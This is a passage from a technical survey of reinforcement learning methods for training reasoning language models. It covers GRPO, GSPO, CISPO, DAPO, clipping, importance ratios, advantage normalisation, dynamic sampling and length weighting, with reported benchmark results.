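| Math-7B, favouring tokens that raise correct responses | 46.8 | 26.6 | 76.9 |
| Math-7B, favouring tokens that lower them | 44.0 | 29.7 | 80.0 |

Deng and colleagues interpret the two settings as a choice between exploiting known solutions and exploring new ones. The Pass@256 scores fit this interpretation, since both models did best when training held back the correct responses already sampled. But strengthening those responses reduced Pass@1 in both models, when under this interpretation it should have made a single sampled answer more reliable.

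### Training only on wrong responses

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained models with penalties alone. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and sampled eight responses to each. One run gave every correct response +1 and ignored the wrong ones, while another gave every wrong response −1 and ignored the correct ones. Neither run subtracted a baseline, because all the remaining rewards were equal and centering would have made them zero. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

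| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct responses at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

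Training with penalties alone achieved almost all of GRPO's improvement in Pass@1 on MATH without reducing Pass@256, while training with rewards alone reduced Pass@256 by nearly 6 points. Entropy stayed close to the original model's level with penalties alone and fell quickly with rewards alone. The Pass@256 differences on AIME are less informative because one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

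Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the logit changes described above. A penalty moves probability to the alternatives the model already considers likely. It hardly affects tokens that the model is nearly certain of, such as those required by grammar, because the change in a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1 - \pi$. The penalties for an error also end once the model no longer makes it.

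This explanation implies that penalties work only if the model's likely alternatives are good, and the experiment with Qwen3-4B supports it. This model can answer with or without a long "thinking" stage, and it scored 94.5% on MATH with thinking. When Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking turned off, penalties alone raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while rewards alone didn't improve it. Suppressing errors was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

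*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that the result depends on the starting model. Penalties alone worked where the model was already strong, but training only on correct responses did better on logic tasks where it was weak. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained only on wrong responses through all three stages matched standard training on problems like those it had trained on and did better on some unfamiliar ones.

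Tang and colleagues tested three models and got less favourable results:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either rewards or penalties alone, but improved more with both.
- A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model got worse with either one alone.
- With penalties alone, Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without reasoning.

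Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after several hundred steps of training with penalties alone, but not when they included correct responses at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best validation results by giving correct responses half the weight of wrong ones. Both results support weighting penalties more heavily than rewards, but the best ratio isn't settled.

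### What clipping does for each sign of the advantage

So far the responses have come from the current policy. In practice, trainers often split a large batch of responses into several parts and update the policy after each one. The later updates then use responses from an older policy, and PPO and GRPO correct for this with the importance ratio and the clip. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, the effect on a token depends on the sign of its advantage:

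| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

When a token has a nonzero gradient, the gradient's weight is the ratio times the advantage. This weight never exceeds 1.2 times the advantage if the advantage is positive, but it has no such limit if the advantage is negative. For example, if a token with a negative advantage has become three times as likely since the program sampled it, the penalty triples.

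The upper limit matters most for unlikely tokens. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With a limit of 1.2, the rare token can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. The common token's limit is 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so the clip doesn't restrict its rise. The DAPO team saw entropy fall quickly in early runs with PPO and GRPO, and concluded that the clip was limiting how much unlikely tokens could rise in probability. Their remedy, *clip-higher*, raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

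The difference adds up over many batches. If the clip stopped a token exactly at its limit each time, the token's probability would take 13 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 with a limit of 1.2, and 10 batches with 1.27. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) confirms that a higher upper limit slows the loss of entropy in models that have already had alignment training. Clipping at the lower limit increases entropy, the opposite of clipping at the upper limit, according to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

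### Limiting the weight instead of dropping the token

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, reports that a higher limit was not enough. The developers took 16 updates from each batch. The original model rarely produced words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The ratios for these words rose sharply after the first update, and the clip then excluded them from the remaining updates.

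MiniMax's method, CISPO, limits the importance ratio but never removes a token's gradient. It maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \text{sg}(\hat\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\right],$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the limited ratio and sg tells the program to treat it as a constant. MiniMax set only an upper limit. With that limit at 1.2 for comparison, the two methods weight a token's gradient as follows:

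| Advantage | Ratio | Weight in PPO | Weight in CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −1.2 |

CISPO keeps reinforcing a useful rare token after PPO has stopped, and it prevents very large penalties. Lambert describes limiting the weights as a trade-off that adds some bias but reduces variance. In MiniMax's test with Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO reached DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best final performance among recent methods.

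Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team disagree with dropping the clip. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, they found that training collapsed early without it when they took several updates per batch, and they warned that CISPO could be unstable for this reason. But they did not test CISPO itself, and their unclipped runs capped the importance ratio at 5, which allows much larger weights than a tightly set CISPO limit would.

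### One ratio per token or one per response

The methods above calculate a separate ratio for each token. If the whole response is the action, the exact correction is a single ratio, the product of all the token ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t.$$

This correction is unbiased, but small differences in token probability multiply across a response. If every token becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response. If every token becomes 1% less likely, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 0.00004. A few responses can therefore carry almost all the weight in a batch.

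The variance grows exponentially with length. Suppose the token ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of $v$. The variance of the product is then

$$(1+v)^T - 1.$$

With $v = 0.01$, meaning a typical token ratio differs from 1 by about 0.1, this is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

Per-token ratios avoid this growth but correct for less. As the blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains, a token's ratio accounts only for the change in that token's probability. It doesn't account for changes in which partial responses the policy reaches or how it continues from them. The clip keeps these errors small by discouraging large changes to the policy.

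Some methods fall between using a separate ratio for each token and using the full product of those ratios. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a cumulative ratio that builds up token by token, and argues that it removes the bias of separate ratios while varying less than the full product. TOPR, another method that Lambert describes, uses one ratio per response and treats positive and negative advantages differently. It leaves the update for correct responses unadjusted, while the ratio for wrong responses can reduce a penalty but never increase it.

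### GSPO's length-normalized ratio

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known method with one ratio per response. GSPO keeps GRPO's group-based advantage but replaces the token ratios with

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. For a response with three token ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, the product is 1.188 and $s$ is its cube root, 1.06. The clip then applies to $s$, so the program keeps or drops the whole response. Without clipping, the gradient is the average, over the responses in the group, of

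$$\frac{s_i A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Every token in a response therefore has the same weight, $s_i A_i/|y_i|$, whereas GRPO gives each token its own.

Averaging makes $s$ vary far less than a single token's ratio, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.9997–1.0004, compared with 0.8–1.27 for GRPO. Within GSPO's range, $s$ changes the size of the gradient by at most 0.04%, so its practical role is to filter out responses whose probability has already moved too far.

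"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with four updates from each batch. With the same computation, GSPO achieved higher training rewards and better results on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba later used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

The test model was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After one update, about 10% of the experts the model used for a given response had changed. Changing experts can sharply alter a token's probability, which makes token ratios erratic. GRPO trained normally only with *routing replay*, which forces the updated model to use the same experts as the old one. GSPO did not need routing replay, because the erratic token ratios largely average out over a response.

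The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than this result. Zheng and colleagues argue that a token ratio can't correct a distribution because it uses only one sample from each next-token distribution. But a response ratio also uses only one sampled response. Importance sampling relies on averaging over many samples, and a batch provides that average in both cases. Under their more general principle, that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, GSPO would use the full product of the token ratios, but it uses a normalized ratio instead. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* points out that this normalized ratio is still biased.

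The normalization also makes the correction depend on length, as *ReSPO* (2026) argues. GSPO treats a 1,000-token response and a 10,000-token response alike at its upper limit of 1.0004, although the first is about 1.5 times as likely as when the program sampled it and the second about 55 times. ReSPO instead applies one fixed function to the full product at every length.

### Per-token ratios as a local approximation

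Five months after GSPO, an overlapping Qwen team made the case for per-token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Write each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, the terms in which two or more of them multiply are negligible, and

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

The right side has the same gradient as a sum of separate token ratios. So when the two policies are close, optimizing a token-level objective improves the expected reward of whole responses.

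When token ratios are close enough to 1, their product is approximately 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. How close they must be depends on the length of the response. Two ratios of 1.1 have a product of 1.21, and the approximation gives 1.20. A thousand ratios of 1.001 have a product of 2.72, but the approximation gives only 2. The approximation requires the total change over the response to be small, and small changes in each token can still add up to a large one.

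Two things separate the policies. One is *staleness*, the updates made since the program sampled the responses. The other is that developers usually generate text with different software from the software that trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. A token's ratio is the product of both effects:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

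where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy as the generation software computes it.

The team tested this account on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using 4,096 mathematics problems and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They ran the generation software at lower numerical precision to widen the gap. With one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with the ratio was the most stable method. Without the ratio, training quickly collapsed, even though the model being trained had the same parameters as the one that generated the responses.

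With two or four updates per batch, training also needed both the clip and routing replay to remain stable. Replaying the experts that the training software had chosen worked best with two updates, but replaying the generation software's choices worked better with four or eight. These results support the approximation, since each measure brings the two policies closer together. They don't show that per-token ratios are better than GSPO's, because the team left clipping whole responses for future work. Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores.

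## What happens when advantages are compared and rescaled within a group?

Comparing responses to the same prompt gives each prompt its own baseline. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own scale. This division changes the training objective, so prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves get more weight than they would in a plain average of success rates.

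### Advantages for correct and wrong responses

Suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves the prompt with probability $p$. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. As Wang and colleagues note in the SPPO paper, GRPO's advantages are then

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

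| Success rate $p$ | Correct, centered only | Wrong, centered only | Correct, GRPO | Wrong, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 |

When rewards are centered but not rescaled, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the average 1 at every success rate.

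### The arcsine objective

The expected reward for a prompt is $p$, so with centered advantages and a large group the average gradient is $\nabla p$. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is 2 at $p = 0.5$, 3.3 at 0.1 and 10 at 0.01. It is also the derivative of a simple function:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

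GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts instead of the average of $p$. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* as one case of a general rule that each way of turning rewards into advantages corresponds to maximizing some increasing function of $p$. Training only on correct responses, with equal total weight for each prompt that has any, approximately maximizes $\log p$. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximizes the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

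The arcsine function is steepest at its two ends. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% increases the function by 0.083, while raising one from 50% to 51% increases it by 0.020. Both improvements raise the average success rate by the same amount.

The result applies to on-policy training. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows why the result does not follow from GRPO's full objective, which averages over responses from an older policy.

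It also assumes a large group. If $m$ of $G$ responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-m)/m}$, which is never more than $\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of eight, this limit is 2.65, however rare the success. The formula that Davis and Recht give for finite groups leads to these weights on $\nabla p$:

| Success rate $p$ | 8 responses | 64 responses | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
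| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 6.74 | 10.05 |

In a very large group, a prompt with a success rate of 1% has five times the weight of one with a success rate of 50%. In a group of eight, the ratio is only 1.4. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves the objective closer to the success rate $p$.

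### Arguments for the division

The weight multiplies $\nabla p$, which is small for very hard and very easy prompts. Suppose a single logit controls whether the policy solves a prompt. The derivative of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update is then proportional to $p(1-p)$ without division by the standard deviation and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Without the division, a prompt at $p = 0.01$ changes its logit about 25 times less than one at $p = 0.5$. With the division, as in GRPO, the difference is about fivefold, so prompts of medium difficulty still produce the largest updates in this simple model.

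*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) justifies dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size that suits the local curvature of each prompt's objective. It also proposes an algorithm that keeps this division but samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the algorithm follows the gradient of the plain success rate while generating few responses to prompts that contribute little to it. The algorithm needs a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation, and that estimate is noisy and lags behind the policy.

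The division has these effects only because it is separate for each prompt, unlike the batch-wide division in REINFORCE++.

### Arguments against it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a "question-level difficulty bias". Their method, Dr. GRPO, centers the rewards but does not divide by the standard deviation. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives an average gradient of $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$ for centered rewards, so Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate.

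Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any other function of $p$ to $p$ itself. With a single prompt, the same policies maximize every increasing function of $p$. This is also true for a whole dataset if the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, and the choice of function then affects only the path that training takes. The choice can also affect the final model if limited capacity forces trade-offs between prompts or if training stops early, as it usually does.

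Dividing by the group's standard deviation also strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because GRPO keeps that penalty out of the advantage. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* contrasts this with including the penalty in the reward, so that the division rescales both.

The most serious problem appears when outcomes depend on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the predicted probability is accurate.

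Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher than the 70% prediction when the event happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. On average it scores about 0.15 lower, so training should favour the accurate prediction. But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the higher-scoring half gets an advantage of +1 and the other half gets −1, whichever outcome occurs. The 90% prediction then receives an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours it instead.

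Bereket and Leskovec tested a minimal model on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest probability available. In a second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the *calibration error*, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

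| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods predicted the likelier outcome with almost the same accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The result doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. When each answer is either correct or wrong, the division cannot reverse the average preference within a prompt, although it still changes the prompts' relative weights.

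### Groups in which every response scores the same

A group contributes nothing to the policy gradient when its responses are all correct or all wrong. The probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the probability that a group of eight responses is all correct or all incorrect is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% at 0.01 or 0.99. Even with 64 responses per group, more than half of the groups contain no correct response when the policy solves the prompt 1% of the time.

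As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct. *DAPO* reports that this leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch and makes the gradient noisier. Its remedy, *dynamic sampling*, discards groups in which every response scores the same and draws new prompts until the batch is full. In its experiments, a full batch had 512 prompts with 16 responses each.

The team started from GRPO and added one change at a time. The scores are for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

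| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + no loss on responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper limit for the clip | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for approaching the length limit | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, but the DAPO team tested it only on top of the other changes, so its effect on plain GRPO could be different. It also requires more generated responses per update, but the team reports that training reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer updates. Generation time depends mainly on the longest responses, so adding prompts increases it less than proportionally.

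Another way to avoid waste is to vary the group size. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few responses and stops if agreement among the answers reaches a threshold set on separate problems. Otherwise, it generates more, up to a maximum. It then drops any group whose rewards are all equal. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, this used 49–70% fewer responses in training than GRPO with a fixed group size, at about the same accuracy.

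### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* considers only groups with both correct and wrong responses. It compares the centered advantage with the true one, which subtracts the exact $p$ instead of the group mean. In these mixed groups, the average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct, mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong, mixed}] = -\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

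The paper concludes that training gives too little credit to correct responses on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong responses on easy ones. The formulas are right, but a numerical example leads to a different interpretation. For $p = 0.1$ and a group of eight, they give:

| Response | True advantage | Average over all groups | Average over mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
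| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.0875 | −0.168 |

The correct response receives 0.7875 rather than 0.9 because including its own reward in its baseline multiplies its advantage by 7/8. Considering only mixed groups makes almost no difference here, because it excludes only groups in which all eight responses are correct, which are extremely rare. The factor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't put hard prompts at a disadvantage.

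The average advantage of wrong responses depends on which groups are counted. Across all groups, it is −0.0875, again 7/8 of the true advantage. This average includes groups in which all eight responses are wrong and each response receives zero. Excluding those groups nearly doubles the average penalty.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect as a flaw in dynamic sampling. In this example, selecting mixed groups multiplies the average advantage of a wrong response by 1.92 and that of a correct response by 1.00. They conclude that training on hard prompts mostly discourages wrong responses instead of using the rare correct ones.

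That conclusion doesn't account for the proportions of correct and wrong responses. In mixed groups, 17.6% of responses are correct, compared with 10% overall. Correct responses contribute 0.176 × 0.7875 = 0.138 to the average advantage and wrong ones contribute 0.824 × (−0.168) = −0.138, so the average is still zero.

### Replacing the prompt or resampling it

What matters for training is the total gradient. For a single prompt without division by the standard deviation, let $g$ be the gradient from one group and $M$ the probability that the group is mixed. Groups that aren't mixed contribute zero, so

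$$\mathbb{E}[g] = M\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{M}.$$

Discarding the other groups therefore increases the magnitude of the average gradient for this prompt without changing its direction. With many prompts, the effect depends on how the program replaces the discarded groups.

If it draws a fresh random prompt each time, prompt $x$ enters the batch in proportion to $M_x$, its own probability of producing a mixed group. When it does, its average gradient is larger by a factor of $1/M_x$. The two factors cancel:

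$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M_x\,\mathbb{E}[g_x \mid \text{mixed}]\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x[M_x]} = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]}{\mathbb{E}_x[M_x]}.$$

Replacing prompts whose responses all receive the same reward changes only the length of the total gradient, which still points towards a higher average success rate. DAPO draws new prompts in this way but also divides advantages by the standard deviation, so its total gradient keeps the direction of GRPO's gradient instead.

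If the program keeps generating new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, every prompt enters the batch equally often and the factor $1/M_x$ remains. For groups of eight, this factor is 1.01 at $p = 0.5$, 1.76 at 0.1 and 12.9 at 0.01. A prompt the policy solves 1% of the time therefore has nearly 13 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would give it only 1.4 times the weight. For very easy and very hard prompts, resampling comes close to maximizing the log-odds of success.

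Selecting mixed groups can bias training, but only if the program favours some prompts by resampling them. The average advantage of a response in a mixed group does not show whether this has happened.

### Giving rare successes more weight

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also proposes a correction, called HA-DW. It keeps a running estimate, $C$, of the policy's overall success rate and compares it with a group's success rate, $\hat p$. The program multiplies each advantage by

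$$\lambda\,e^{\pm|\hat p - C|}.$$

The sign is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones when the group's success rate is below $C$, and the reverse when it is above $C$. If $C$ is 0.5 and one of eight responses is correct, then, leaving aside the constant $\lambda$, the correct response's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and each wrong response's advantage by 0.69.

HA-DW improved the average score on five mathematics tests for all three models and all three training methods:

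| Model | GRPO | GSPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 47.1 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 50.7 → 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 24.9 → 25.8 | 26.5 → 28.1 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO with 16 responses per prompt averaged 47.0, lower than HA-DW with eight. HA-DW also leads to longer responses, so the paper also compares the methods when both generated 120 million tokens in training. In that comparison, HA-DW's lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 1.5.

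Gan and colleagues use a simpler rule. They double the advantages of correct responses in groups where fewer than half the responses are correct. Adding this rule to DAPO raised the average score on seven mathematics tests to about 5 points above the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, for both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They report the best checkpoint of each method, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

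Both rules give hard prompts more weight, which is a more likely explanation for these gains than bias in the original advantages. The average gradient of a response's log-probability is $\nabla p / p$ for correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for wrong ones, so rewarding correct responses and penalizing wrong ones push in the same direction on average. Correct responses supply a fraction $1-p$ of the prompt's gradient, or 90% at $p = 0.1$. Doubling their advantages then multiplies the whole gradient by about 1.9, much as if the prompt appeared in the batch nearly twice as often.

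Extra weight on hard prompts does not always help. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into sets by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts, then trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on each set. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and problems the model had failed all eight times helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset.

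The paper also reports results from training models on one problem at a time. Training on some of the hardest problems improved the model's accuracy on other problems, but training on many of them reduced it, sometimes below its original level. The rewarded responses to the harmful problems often contained no valid reasoning. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only the number 40, which happened to be correct.

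This is compatible with the gains from HA-DW and Gan and colleagues' rule. In the same experiments, adding harder problems almost always helped as long as the starting model solved them at least once in eight attempts. Both rules act only on groups with at least one correct response, which excludes problems the model never solves. However, they amplify a lucky guess as much as a sound solution.

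## Does response length distort the update?

A method that computes one advantage for a whole response still needs a rule for weighting the response's tokens. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which favours short correct responses and long wrong ones. This can make the average update lower the success rate. Giving every token equal weight across responses avoids the problem, but long responses then account for most of the update.

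### Three ways to spread an advantage over tokens

In a group of $G$ responses, the three common rules multiply the advantage $A_i$ at each token of response $i$ by

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}, \qquad \text{DAPO: } \frac{1}{\sum_j |y_j|}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{1}{G\,L},$$

where $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum length that the program allows.

In the earlier group of four, the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Suppose the correct response has 300 tokens and the wrong ones have 100, 600 and 1,000, for a total of 2,000, and let $L$ be 1,000. The table gives the weights for the shortest and longest wrong responses, in thousandths. It uses −0.58 for all three rules to isolate the effect of length, although Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation.

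| Rule | Each token, 100-token response | Each token, 1,000-token response | Whole 100-token response | Whole 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.45 | −0.145 | −145 | −145 |
| DAPO | −0.29 | −0.29 | −29 | −290 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.145 | −0.145 | −14.5 | −145 |

The learning rate can offset differences in overall size between the rows, so only the ratio between the two responses matters. Under GRPO, the two responses have the same total weight, so each token of the short response gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. Under the other two rules, every token in the group gets the same penalty, so the long response gets ten times the total penalty of the short one.

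DAPO and Dr. GRPO can still weight tokens differently across prompts. If DAPO divides by the number of tokens in a single group, each token gets less weight when the prompt's responses are long. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch removes this difference. *λ-GRPO* (2025) controls the weighting with a learned parameter that favours longer responses when positive and shorter ones when negative.

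### Why dividing by length changes the objective

REINFORCE gives every token the full advantage and never divides by the response's length. Dividing by a constant changes only the size of the update. Dividing by the response's own length, $T$, changes what the update maximizes. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that for a fixed baseline $b$ the average update becomes

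$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{T}\right] - b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\right].$$

The baseline term would be zero without the division, so dividing makes the baseline affect the average update as well as the noise. The first term on the right favours correct responses, especially short ones. The second term has a minus sign, so it favours longer responses whether or not they are correct.

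### Short correct responses and long wrong ones

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, described how the effect depends on the sign of the advantage. A short correct response gets a larger reward per token than a long one, so the policy learns to be brief when it is right, while a long wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which makes the policy drift towards long wrong answers.

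Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO's division by length may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model, which was trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, was developing reasoning ability.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, responses at first grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. After the reward had nearly levelled off, they kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was similar. Responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also grew under GRPO, and much less under Dr. GRPO.

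These experiments removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The same is true of the paper's best result, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight GPUs.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published objective doesn't contain it, and some of this code was older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the division came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block divides by a constant, which is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the same code divides by a length that varies between responses. Two of the five projects had reported growing response lengths with PPO, so the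 division may have affected those results too.

### Do long wrong responses dominate a token average?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises giving every response equal weight, the opposite of Dr. GRPO's rule. It warns that weighting every token equally lets long responses dominate the loss and rewards length regardless of correctness.

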